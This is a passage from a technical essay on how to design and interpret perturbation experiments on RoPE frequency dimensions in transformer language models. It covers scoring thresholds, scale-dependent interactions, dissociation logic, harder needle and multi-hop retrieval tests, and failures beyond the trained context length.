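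Researchers who study scaling have long argued about the same kind of distortion. Some abilities seem absent from small language models and seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes them as showing that a smooth rise in the probability of being correct can look like a sudden jump when the score has a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reprints one of their figures, in which GPT-3's accuracy changes sharply on longer target answers, as $p^n$ would predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the point that loss and token-level probability improve smoothly where exact match jumps.

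Other studies found jumps that survive a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the probability of the correct option all began to improve at about the same training loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds and replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token. The seeds still fell into separate clusters. The survey that reprints the figure also disputes that the jumps vanish, and lists modular arithmetic among the tasks that stay discontinuous.

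*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task. Exact match is a sensible measure of usefulness, because a passphrase with one wrong character is useless. But a perturbation study is meant to find out what happened inside the model, and four correct characters out of five are strong evidence that the model found the code. For such codes, it is useful to report the largest loss on any token alongside exact match, because the worst character decides whether the answer counts. If that loss also jumps between two doses, the scoring threshold can't be the whole explanation.

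### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The claim that a perturbation harms distant lookup more than nearby lookup describes a statistical interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Psychologists have long known that many interactions depend on the scale of measurement. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in the first condition and falls more steeply in the second, so people seem to forget faster in the second. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the probability of recalling it. With the same data, two of the curves implied faster forgetting in the second condition, one implied equal forgetting, and one implied slower forgetting.

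Published results for a recent RoPE method show the same ambiguity. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested its method on a difficult needle benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B. The score rose from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Whether the method helps more with short or long texts depends on how we express the gain:

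| Scale | Gain at 4,000 tokens | Gain at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| Log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Percent of the starting score | 54% | 69% |

Loftus gives a rule for which interactions survive every change of scale, assuming only that a higher ability gives a higher score. The lines on the graph must cross or touch, whichever of the two factors is on the horizontal axis. This is because a change of scale can change the distances between scores but not their order. All other interactions are removable, meaning some choice of scale makes them disappear.

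Chiang and Yogatama's result for Llama-3.1-8B passes this test. The unperturbed model did better when the answer was in the first document than in the last, and masking 16 low-frequency dimensions reversed that order. No rescaling can remove the reversal, so a difference in difficulty between the two positions can't explain it. The reversal could still come from a preference for the last document rather than a loss of distant lookup. The test also requires the same curve to apply at both positions, which is plausible for one question-answering task but makes no sense for recall and perplexity, because they have no common order to reverse.

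A researcher can sometimes detect a real interaction without a crossing by using a larger design. Suppose the design has three distances, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three perturbations, $p$, $q$ and $r$. If ability is just the sum of a distance effect and a perturbation effect, then whenever $r+b>q+c$ and $q+a>p+b$, adding the two inequalities gives $r+a>p+c$. Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation. In one of Loftus's invented tables, the scores satisfy the first two inequalities (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.45 against 0.35) but violate the third (0.50 against 0.55). No change of scale can therefore turn the data into a simple sum, even though the rows all have the same order and so do the columns.

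Loftus explicitly excludes scores of exactly 0 or 1 from the argument. A model that scores 100% could have any ability above some level, so it may lose a great deal of ability and still score 100%. Lines that touch at the ceiling are therefore not evidence of anything.

### What a double dissociation can and can't rule out

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with patients, and Tim Shallice discussed task difficulty as an explanation of single dissociations in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). A double dissociation is stronger evidence because it compares two patients on one task and then on the other, so the tasks need no common scale. For attention dimensions, this means comparing the effects of zeroing low-frequency and high-frequency dimensions on needle recall, then on perplexity. Comparing the fall in recall with the rise in perplexity would require a common scale.

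Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. It can do so if one task improves and the other worsens as the same quantity increases. Attention offers a natural candidate for such a quantity. Suppose a model has one internal balance between distant and nearby tokens, which different perturbations shift in opposite directions:

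| Condition | Shift in the balance towards distant tokens | Distant lookup | Nearby lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | −4 | 20% | 100% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbation B | +4 | 100% | 20% |

These invented scores form a perfect double dissociation, even though the perturbations changed only one quantity. A researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for distant and nearby lookup.

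Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a reversed association, in which two scores change in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Suppose perturbation C lowers both scores in the table to 70%. Both scores fall between no perturbation and C, but between A and B one rises and the other falls. No single quantity can produce both changes if each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases.

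Slight harm to the spared task can strengthen the evidence for a split. Suppose both scores start at 98%, perturbation A lowers distant lookup to 20% and nearby lookup to 94%, and perturbation B does the reverse. The baseline, A and B are enough to form a reversed association, because each perturbation lowers both scores, but A lowers distant lookup more and B lowers nearby lookup more. The four-point drops must be larger than the sampling error. If the spared task stays at 100%, we can't tell whether its underlying ability fell, rose or stayed the same.

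The same logic shows a weakness in Chiang and Yogatama's results for OLMo-2-32B. Question answering lost more at the first dose, and GSM8K lost more at the larger ones. Both scores fell at every step, so a single declining ability is enough to explain the reversal if the two scores follow differently shaped curves as it declines.

Kadlec and van Rooij, responding to this debate, accept that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. This is a modest conclusion for a transformer, where a perturbation could change many quantities, because it doesn't identify which ones produced the pattern. They might be the sharpness of attention and the strength of copying, neither of which is specific to a distance.

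Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject in a 2003 editorial in *Cortex*, *What can we infer from double dissociations?* Defenders of the method reply that they always meant a dissociation as evidence rather than logical proof, and that its strength depends on how well the competing explanations fit. They say that anyone who proposes a single process has to identify it and explain why one task should get worse as it increases, and that for many pairs of tasks no such explanation is plausible. This reply seems right to me as a rule of inference, but the balance between distant and nearby attention is a plausible single-process explanation, so it needs its own test.

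Researchers can run that test directly on a language model, though not on a patient. They can record how much attention goes to distant and nearby tokens under each perturbation and check whether the perturbations shifted the balance in opposite directions.

### Making the needle harder to find

The simplest way to avoid the ceiling is to use a harder needle. In RULER's tasks, the needle can be a word, a seven-digit number or a UUID. The text can also contain similar needles with different keys, only one of which answers the question. In the hardest version of this setting, the haystack consists entirely of similar needles. The model may also have to return several values stored under one key, or answer several queries at once.

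Yi-34B scored almost perfectly with the standard needle, and each of these settings lowered its score. UUIDs caused the largest drop among the needle types. At 256,000 tokens, filling the haystack with similar needles lowered the score by about 40 points, and going from one query to eight lowered it by about 15. When several values shared a key, the model often repeated some and left out others.

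*NoLiMa* (2025) makes the lookup harder by removing words shared between the question and the needle. In an ordinary needle test, the question repeats words from the needle, such as "secret passphrase", and a head can find the needle by matching them. In an invented example of the NoLiMa style, the needle is "Ilse lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Which character has been to Paris?" Connecting the two requires the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

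The difference in difficulty is large even at the same length. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* also reports these scores for unmodified models, in percent:

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, document questions (QA-1) | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, document questions (QA-1) | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
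| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

In Bayram's tests, Qwen2.5-7B found every passphrase at 4,096 tokens, so at about the same length one model scores 100%, 86% or 37%, depending on the lookup. Lengthening the text may not be enough to bring the score below 100%, since Bayram found that Qwen's unperturbed recall was still 1.00 at 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-4B scored only 4.0% at 32,000 tokens, so a perturbation could lower its score very little.

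Other work from 2026 also uses more than one needle. *LeRoPE* (2026), which lets models learn their RoPE frequencies, found single-needle retrieval saturated in all its 2.5-billion-parameter models within their training length, so it compared them using 1 to 31 competing needles and found differences. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and added a second needle that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it. Models must also cite the needle that supports their answer. This would be useful in a perturbation study because a model that cites the right needle but answers wrongly has found the information and failed at a later step.

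These settings make different operations harder. A longer code mostly tests whether the model can copy accurately. Similar needles test whether it can tell one key from another, and NoLiMa also requires knowledge stored in the weights. A perturbation that lowers NoLiMa scores but not passphrase scores may have damaged the model's ability to match by meaning rather than its ability to retrieve over a distance. Similar needles are usually the best choice for comparing near and far, because the researcher can adjust their number in small steps while the model still has to match a key and copy a value.

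### Matching the baselines

Suppose an unperturbed model finds the right locker code 80% of the time at 3,000 tokens and 97% of the time at 50 tokens. The researcher can add similar lockers to the nearby version until it also scores 80%, removing an equal amount of filler to keep the length constant. Both scores then have equal room to fall. However, the two prompts are no longer identical, so the unmatched version is worth reporting too.

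Tasks with equal baseline accuracy can still differ in how sensitive they are to a perturbation. In one hypothetical task, every prompt is equally hard and the model has an 80% chance on each. In another, 80% of the prompts are very easy and the rest are impossible. Lowering the model's ability by two units on the logistic scale reduces the first score from 80% to 35%. The second score stays within half a point of 80% if the model's ability starts 8 units above the difficulty of the easy prompts. Only the first task then appears to depend on the perturbed dimensions, even though the loss of ability is the same in both.

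Guessing causes a similar problem. A score of 80% on four-option questions means that the model can answer about 73% of them, if it guesses at random on the rest. Random guesses are rarely right on open questions, so the same score there means that it can answer roughly 80%.

Matching baseline scores at 100% is the least informative option. All five models in Bayram's comparison at 50% head coverage had an unperturbed recall of 1.00, yet zeroing their low-frequency dimensions had widely different effects. The models may differ in how much they rely on those dimensions, or only in how far they were above the level needed for a perfect score. Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly has the same drawback, because it sets the baseline to 100% and hides how close the model was to failing.

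A better approach is to match the tasks on how they respond to general damage. The researcher first applies a neutral perturbation, such as zeroing random dimensions, at several doses and plots one task's score against the other's. If the result for the low-frequency perturbation falls on the same curve, there is no evidence that the perturbation is selective, even if one score drops much more than the other. If the result falls well away from the curve, difficulty and scoring alone can't explain the difference.

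Bayram's dose series could supply such a comparison with little extra work. Zeroing 64 random dimensions per head lowered OLMo-2's recall to 0.375, and zeroing somewhere between 16 and 32 low-frequency dimensions should lower it to the same level. Measuring perplexity at both points would compare the two perturbations at equal damage to retrieval. If perplexity is clearly lower after the low-frequency perturbation, that perturbation is more selective for retrieval than random damage. If the two perplexities are about the same, the apparent selectivity at 16 dimensions probably reflects a difference in how much damage it takes to change each score.

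## Which dimensions count as long-range at a given context length?

Even with well-matched tasks, a researcher has to choose which dimensions to perturb. How far a given rotary pair turns between two tokens depends on the RoPE base and the distance between the tokens, so the same pair can turn many times in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Researchers usually choose pairs by rank, for example the eight slowest, which doesn't account for these differences.

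### Wavelength against context length

A natural dividing line is a wavelength equal to the length of the text, $L$. A slower pair never completes a turn within the text. From the wavelength formula, pair $p$ is on the slow side of the line if

$$p>\frac d2\,\log_b\frac{L}{2\pi}.$$

In a head with 64 rotary pairs, this many have a wavelength longer than the text:

| Context length (tokens) | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
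|---|---|---|
| 512 | 33 | 42 |
| 4,096 | 18 | 32 |
| 8,192 | 14 | 29 |
| 32,768 | 4 | 22 |
| 131,072 | 0 | 15 |

At base 10,000, pair 48 has a wavelength of 6,283 tokens, so it counts as slow in a text of 4,096 tokens and fast in one of 8,192. This cutoff isn't strict, since at least one channel in a Llama model supports retrieval over distances longer than its wavelength.

The slow pairs also differ greatly in how far they turn. At OLMo-2's base of 500,000, the eight slowest pairs turn by at most 2.4 degrees over all 4,096 tokens, which changes each pair's contribution to the score by no more than about 4% of its amplitude. At base 10,000, the eight slowest pairs turn by 27 to 74 degrees over the same text. Zeroing the eight slowest pairs therefore removes some distance information from a model such as Llama-2, but almost none from OLMo-2.

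Bayram describes low-frequency pairs as those that "remain distinguishable over long distances". That description fits pairs whose wavelength is close to the length of the text. At base 500,000, pair 32 turns by 81 degrees over 1,000 tokens and by 243 degrees over 3,000, so it can help a head tell the two distances apart. Pair 56 turns by only 0.6 and 1.8 degrees over the same distances, so it is nearly useless for judging how far away a token is, though it can be used to recognise the token at any position.

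Fast pairs can support a distant lookup if the distance is known exactly. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention score highest at that distance. A head that always attended to the token 3,000 back would need its fast pairs, because only they change enough from one token to the next to distinguish that token from the one 2,999 back. A low frequency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a long-range role.

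### What do the slow pairs contribute?

If the slowest pairs are barely sensitive to distance, zeroing them may harm retrieval because the head can no longer match content. Barbero and colleagues proposed that low frequencies are used to match content and high frequencies to track position, after measuring the size of the query and key coordinates in Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations. Most of the size was in the low frequencies. Two heads in the first layer were unusual in using the highest frequencies, and both attended by position alone, one to the current token and the other to the previous one. A head without any rotation provably cannot learn either pattern.

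A single head can also use both kinds of pair. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that it uses the highest frequencies to detect an apostrophe in the previous position, and believe it uses a low-frequency pair to attend to the start marker.

To test whether the slow pairs need their rotation, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a context of about 8,000 tokens and a base of 10,000, rotating only some of the pairs:

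| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity, Wiki | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The model without rotation in its slowest quarter did as well as the standard one. But removing rotation from the fastest quarter changed perplexity by less than half a percent, so perplexity hardly distinguishes the slowest quarter from the fastest here. *AdaRoPE* includes a similar comparison in four other models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Partial rotation lowered perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, in all four (from 17.45 to 16.95 in a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama), while average accuracy on seven short tasks changed by about half a point or less. These results show that a model can learn to do without slow rotation, but not how a model trained with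 slow rotation uses it.

### Freezing the slow pairs in finished models

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, froze the slowest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs in every head of existing models, removing those pairs' rotation without retraining the models. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103 at 4,096 tokens. The third column below gives the largest turn that any frozen pair would have made over the whole text, calculated from each model's base.

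| Model and base | Pairs frozen | Largest turn removed | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 500,000 | Slowest 25% | 3% of a cycle | 2.29 → 2.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, 500,000 | Slowest 50% | 92% | 2.29 → 84.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000,000 | Slowest 25% | 2% | 6.22 → 6.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000,000 | Slowest 50% | 65% | 6.22 → 7.46 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10,000 | Slowest 10% | about 17% | 2.54 → 2.58 |
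| Llama-2-7B, 10,000 | Slowest 25% | 65% | 2.54 → over 100 |
| Gemma-7B, 10,000 | Slowest 10% | about 17% | 2.52 → 2.70 |
| Gemma-7B, 10,000 | Slowest 25% | 65% | 2.52 → 81.66 |
| Phi-3-small, 1,000,000 | Slowest 10% | about 0.3% | 2.84 → 46.11 |

In the first four models, freezing pairs that turned a long way did harm, while freezing pairs that hardly turned did not. The slowest quarter of pairs was essential in Llama-2 but dispensable in Llama-3, because with Llama-2's base of 10,000, some pairs in that quarter turn by well over half a cycle.

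Phi-3 is the exception. Oka and colleagues suggest that its sparse attention, which blocks many connections between tokens, makes it depend on the low-frequency pairs for long-range position. This is hard to believe because the frozen pairs would have turned by only about one degree. Freezing the slowest 25% instead of 10% also left perplexity almost the same, at 46.36. A fault in how the modified code ran on this model would explain both facts better.

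Oka and colleagues conclude from the harmless cases that these dimensions are "only weakly utilized". The experiment doesn't establish this, because it removed the dimensions' rotation but left their content in place. WikiText perplexity is also a poor test of retrieval, and the low baseline perplexities suggest that some of these models had seen the articles in training.

Zeroing such pairs suggests that they do matter for retrieval. The largest query and key values in OLMo-2 should be around pairs 34 to 38, according to a formula in the same paper. Oka and colleagues consider the slower pairs to be weakly used, yet OLMo-2 lost most of its recall when Bayram zeroed pairs 48 to 63 in the retrieval heads.

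Comparing different models and readouts in this way is still indirect. Three perturbations of the same pairs, on the same needle prompts, would be a proper test:

| What retrieval needs from the slow pairs | Rotation frozen | Coordinates averaged over tokens before rotation | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recall holds | Recall falls | Recall falls |
| Distance | Recall falls | Recall holds | Recall falls |

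Bayram's zeroing gives only the last column, where both explanations predict the same result.

### Other evidence for content matching

To speed up long-context models, *Full Attention Strikes Back* trains a small projection for each retrieval head that compresses the query and key to 16 numbers before RoPE rotates them. Comparing these numbers was enough to find the tokens that matter to the head with over 90% recall. The comparison doesn't use the distance that RoPE encodes, so retrieval heads can find most of what they need without it. However, the projection draws on all the coordinates of the query and key, so the result doesn't show that the content is in the slow pairs. The method also selected many tokens, keeping about 8,500 of 35,483 in one comparison to recover 90% of the attention.

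Some models leave part of each head unrotated. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, for example, apply RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. The remaining dimensions have no wavelength and carry no RoPE signal about distance, but a head can still use them to match a distant token.

Slow pairs are also active when no distant text is present. Wu and colleagues measured how Llama-2-7B distributes its query and key energy across frequencies on GSM8K and on Alpaca, a set of instructions. On both, most of the energy was in a narrow range of low frequencies and the distribution varied little between prompts, so the model evidently doesn't switch to its fast pairs for short texts.

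The preference for slow pairs may be a side effect of how RoPE combines content with position. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) tests PoPE, an alternative that separates the two. In small models trained on web text, RoPE produced large values at only a few frequencies. With PoPE, the model used the whole range more evenly and had large values at the high frequencies in every layer except the first. If the preference is a side effect of RoPE, models need the slow pairs at short distances too, which fits the collapse on GSM8K.

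### Frequency bands and the trained length

The large query and key values tend to fall in a few neighbouring rotary pairs, which Oka and colleagues call a frequency band. To locate it, they found the pair with the largest values at each token, took the most common pair across the text, and averaged its index over all heads and layers.

They argue that the position of the band follows from the base and the trained length. Over a training text of length $L$, the cosine of a pair with rate $\omega$ has the variance

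$$V(x)=\frac12+\frac{\sin 2x}{4x}-\Big(\frac{\sin x}{x}\Big)^2,\qquad x=\omega L.$$

For a very slow pair, the cosine hardly changes and the variance is close to zero. The maximum is at $x\approx3.66$ radians, or 0.58 of a turn. If training concentrates the large values where the rotation varies most, the band should be near pair

$$p^*=\frac d2\,\log_b\frac{L}{3.66}.$$

The formula predicts indices of 49 for Llama-2, 38 for Llama-3 and 43 for Qwen3. The measured indices are 53.5, 43.4 and 51.0, which Oka and colleagues describe as about 1.1 times the prediction. But the index is an exponent, so a small error in it produces a large error in wavelength. At the measured index, a pair turns by about 18% of a cycle over the trained length in Llama-3 and about 11% in Qwen3, instead of the predicted 58%. The bands are in slower pairs than predicted, as we would expect if stability mattered more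 than sensitivity to position in these models.

The same paper shows that training can change which pairs matter. In small models with a base of 10,000, the average band index was 30, 46 and 52 for trained lengths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. At a base of 500,000, it stayed between 17 and 18, while the formula predicts a rise from 24 to 31. Oka and colleagues checked the formula on these small models only where the base equalled the trained length. They list a prediction of 59 for all three cases, close to the measured values of about 60. But the formula actually gives 51 to 53, so it matches the measurements less closely than they report.

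*Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy*, by some of the same researchers, examines the conflicting claims about high and low frequencies. Its entropy metric measures whether the energy of each rotary pair's activity along the text is concentrated in a few frequencies or spread over many. In Llama-4, which has layers with and without RoPE, periodic patterns appeared only in the layers with RoPE and were not confined to one end of the spectrum. Weakening the dimensions with extreme entropy did not significantly change accuracy and slightly improved perplexity on average.

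*周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明*, a short Japanese paper on the same metric by 岡, 花房 and colleagues, concludes that the bands are essential to performance, that the periodic patterns are redundant, and that neither belongs specifically to high or low frequencies. This is a good reason to choose dimensions by what a head does with them as well as by rank, but it doesn't settle which ones are long-range. The accuracy tests in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* were HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and MMLU, according to a third-party summary, and none of these requires distant text.

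Part of the conflict may simply come from the use of different perturbations. Barbero and colleagues removed the rotation from slow pairs and found them dispensable, whereas Chiang and Yogatama masked slow pairs entirely and found them crucial. Both results can be true of the same pairs, since masking removes more than the rotation.

### A wide target or a distant one?

The synthetic experiment in *AdaRoPE* shows that slow pairs can also carry distance information. A model with one layer and one attention head reads a sequence of background tokens containing a single needle token, and has to classify whether the needle lies inside a target window with centre $c$ and width $W$. The needle is the same token inside and outside the window, so the head has to use its position.

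The shift from fast to slow pairs as the window widened from 1 to 512 tokens follows from Fourier analysis, in which a narrow peak needs high frequencies and a broad one consists mostly of low frequencies. Because the experiment varied the window's width rather than its distance, the result doesn't show that distant targets need slow pairs. Theory predicts that a window one token wide would need fast pairs even if it were far away.

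In an ordinary needle test, the needle can be almost anywhere, so the window is effectively the whole text. A retrieval head then benefits from pairs that rotate slowly relative to the text's length, even when the text is short. At 128 tokens and base 10,000, 43 of the 64 pairs have a wavelength longer than the text. This may be why Jin and colleagues could destroy passkey retrieval within 128 tokens by disrupting low-frequency dimensions.

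*AdaRoPE* also reports a result that doesn't fit a simple link between retrieval and low frequencies. A 135-million-parameter model learned new frequencies for each head during context extension. Long-text perplexity was most sensitive to the changes in the top retrieval head, and these changes had strengthened certain middle-to-high frequencies. The result comes from one head in a very small model, but it is a reason to test the middle of the range as well as the two ends.

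### Three effects of a longer context

A longer text usually increases the lookup distance and the number of competing tokens, and it may exceed the model's training length. Bayram's run at 8,192 tokens, for example, doubled both the distance and the number of competing tokens.

In the invented head from the beginning, increasing the number of irrelevant tokens from 500 to 3,500 reduces the relevant token's share of attention as much as lowering its score by $\ln 7\approx1.9$. How much this matters in practice depends on the head. *AdaRoPE* measures the effective number of tokens a head attends to as $1/\sum_i\alpha_i^2$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. In Llama-3-8B, one head stayed near 1 or 2 tokens at every context length, while another attended to a few hundred, a number that increased with context length.

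RoPE makes it possible to change the lookup distance without changing the text, because the position numbers are an input that the researcher controls. If every token after the planted fact has its position number raised by 3,000, the fact is 3,000 positions farther from the question, but the model reads the same words and has the same number of tokens to attend to. To change only the competition, the researcher can add filler before the fact, which leaves its distance from the question as it was. To change only the trained length, two models that are otherwise identical have to read the same prompt. A full set of conditions could look like this:

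| Condition | Lookup distance | Tokens in the text | Trained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 500 | 4,096 |
| Greater distance | 3,400 | 500 | 4,096 |
| More competition | 400 | 3,500 | 4,096 |
| Both | 3,400 | 3,500 | 4,096 |
| Both, beyond the trained length | 3,400 | 3,500 | 1,024 |

The researcher runs each condition with and without the perturbation and compares how much the perturbation lowers the answer's margin in each. If the margin falls more in the second condition than in the first, distance itself matters. If the drop grows only in the third, the perturbation has made the head more vulnerable to competition. A standard comparison of short and long needle tests contrasts the first condition with the fourth or fifth, so it can't distinguish these cases.

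A jump in the position numbers is unusual input, so the test needs a control in which the fact comes after the jump and stays close to the question. The unperturbed model should pass both versions. Adding the same number to every position would not change any distances, and the attention scores would stay the same because RoPE depends only on differences in position.

The last condition requires training small models, as Oka and colleagues did. Comparing an existing model with its long-context version avoids this training, but the long-context version usually has different frequencies and has been trained further. Even when two models differ only in trained length, that difference can move the band. The same eight dimension pairs may then include the band in one model and miss it in the other, so it helps to measure where the large values are before choosing what to perturb.

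### Failures beyond the trained length

During training, a fast pair passes through every angle many times, but a pair with a wavelength longer than the training text covers only part of the circle. Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2024) identify these insufficiently trained frequencies as one reason why RoPE models fail on longer texts. In Llama-2, with a trained length of 4,096 tokens and a base of 10,000, the 18 slowest pairs never complete the circle. These are the same pairs that a researcher would label long-range, and at 8,192 tokens they reach angles that did not occur in training.

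Suppose one of them, pair 55, has an amplitude of 4, and a matching token starts with an angle of zero. Within the trained length, the pair's contribution falls from 4.0 at the shortest distances to 0.3 at 4,096 tokens, so it never lowers the matching token's score. At 8,192 tokens the contribution is −4.0, which does lower the score. Zeroing the pair would therefore lower the score for a match 1,000 tokens away but raise it for a match 8,192 tokens away. A perturbation that harms retrieval within the trained length might improve it at longer distances, and an average over both could show no effect.

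Oka and colleagues give a real example of how such failures can look like long-range damage. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 1,024 tokens with a base of 1,024. Then they changed only the base at inference, which slows the rotation without touching the weights:

| Base at inference | HellaSwag accuracy (%) | Perplexity at 1,024 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens | Needle retrieval works up to |
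|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 44.80 | 19.88 | over 100 | 1,024 tokens |
| 2,048 | 45.10 | 19.90 | over 100 | 2,048 tokens |
| 8,192 | 44.91 | 21.08 | 19.58 | mostly about 4,096 tokens |

The learned weights are identical in all three rows, and the rotation angles explain most of the difference in results. In training, the slowest pair turned by up to about 64 degrees. At 4,096 tokens, it reaches about 255 degrees with the original base of 1,024 but only about 33 degrees with a base of 8,192, which is within the range seen in training. If a researcher started from the last row and treated the return to a base of 1,024 as a perturbation, retrieval at 4,096 tokens would collapse, while the short task and short-context perplexity would stay the same or improve slightly. The researcher could easily mistake this for a textbook dissociation between long-range and local tasks.

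Larger models show the same sensitivity. *AdaRoPE* extends Llama-3-8B from its original 8,000 tokens to 64,000 without changing the model's other weights. The model scored 12.80 on RULER at 64,000 tokens with YaRN, a standard method that rescales the frequencies by a fixed rule. Its score rose to 51.87 after the researchers tuned only the frequencies and the attention scaling on 100 texts. A perturbation study using YaRN at 64,000 tokens would have started near the minimum score, and researchers could easily have concluded that the model lacked long-range retrieval.

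Other methods recover long-context performance by changing how the model handles position. Xiong and Fan (2025), in *DoPE*, treat part of the position signal as noise and report better needle retrieval at up to 64,000 tokens after correcting it. *Massive Activations in DroPE* describes a method that removes RoPE entirely from a trained model and then briefly recalibrates the model, which extends the usable context without training on longer texts.

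Slowing the rotation is therefore a useful check when a model fails on a long text. If the unperturbed model can retrieve the information at a lower rate, unfamiliar angles caused at least part of the failure. The main comparison should stay within the trained length, where the unperturbed model can do the task and every pair of dimensions turns through angles that it covered in training. For models with extended context, that length is the longest text used in the extension training, which can be much shorter than the advertised maximum.

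## What does multi-hop recall add, and how can it mislead?

Multi-hop recall requires the model to find several distant facts, where needle retrieval requires only one. It also adds operations that have little to do with distance, and small losses in accuracy on each fact compound. A sharp drop in a multi-hop score is therefore weak evidence that the perturbed dimensions are long-range.

### Three kinds of multi-hop task

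In RULER's variable-tracking task, the text assigns a number to one variable and later statements pass it on to others, as in this invented example:

> [filler] VAR QA = 70318 [filler] VAR LM = QA [filler] VAR ZT = LM [filler] Which variables have the value 70318?

The answer is QA, LM and ZT. The last statement doesn't mention the number, so the model should have to follow the chain to include ZT. However, the default setting has a single chain with four hops, according to *Expansion Span* (2024). Every variable in the text then belongs to the answer, so a model can list every name after "VAR" without following any links. The prompt template in *Learning how to Forget* (2026) even states how many variables to list. Adding a second chain with a different number only partly solves the problem, because Hsieh and colleagues check whether the right names are present, and a model that lists the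 variables of both chains isn't penalized for the extra names.

*BABILong* (2024) scatters short facts between the sentences of PG-19 books. An invented two-fact question looks like this:

> [book text] Mary picked up the apple. [book text] Mary travelled to the office. [book text] Where is the apple?

Most of the facts are distractors. An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), lists up to 68 facts in the two-fact task and up to 320 in the three-fact task. Unlike an ordinary needle test, these tasks also require the model to work out which of Mary's visits came last, since she may visit several rooms.

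The third kind takes questions about real documents from datasets such as HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. To answer "Which museum displays the manuscript by Alan Reed's son?", the model needs one passage about the son and his manuscript, and another about the museum.

### Are all the hops necessary?

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested whether models need every hop to answer multi-hop questions. They took questions that a model answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one hop, and asked again. Averaged over three recent models, the model no longer found the answer after only 27.4% of deletions on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. In the other cases, the models may have remembered the answer from training or reached it by a shorter route through the remaining text.

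This limits what a perturbation can show. Deleting one needed paragraph lowered accuracy on MuSiQue from 87.4% to 65.4%, so a perturbation that only made one needed paragraph completely inaccessible would lower these models' accuracy by only about 22 points. The smaller models in most perturbation studies store fewer facts and may depend more on the text, so researchers should repeat the deletion test on the model they perturb.

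Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions with invented names and complete competing paths. For example, if Evan's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the manuscripts are in different museums, the model has to use the family relation to choose between them. On 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, the share of deletions that prevented a correct answer rose to 94.4%. The rebuilt questions are much harder for weaker models. On a set of 73, the average accuracy of six older models, including GPT-4o, fell from 65.5% to 19.5%, so a 7-billion-parameter model might score near the minimum even before perturbation. Without the competing paths, the older models still averaged 58.8%, but deletions were less likely to prevent a correct answer. In three recent models, they did so 57.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the full version.

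The long-context version has 216 questions with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Sixteen models, each at its highest reasoning effort, scored between 26.1% (Kimi K2.6) and 82.6% (Claude Opus 5), with GPT-5.6 Sol second at 64.5%. The same models scored between 35.2% and 94.4% when the questions were multiple-choice, compared with 58.3% to 72.2% on the original multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2.

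### The local part of each hop

In the earlier example of Mira's locker, the model has to find "Mira has locker 40" and "Locker 40 opens with 7KQ2M" by matching content over a long distance. It must also bind the number 40 to Mira rather than to a person in the next sentence, which is a local operation. Attention heads that look one or a few tokens back can do this by passing information about a name to the words beside it. These heads may rely on high-frequency dimensions, as the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B do.

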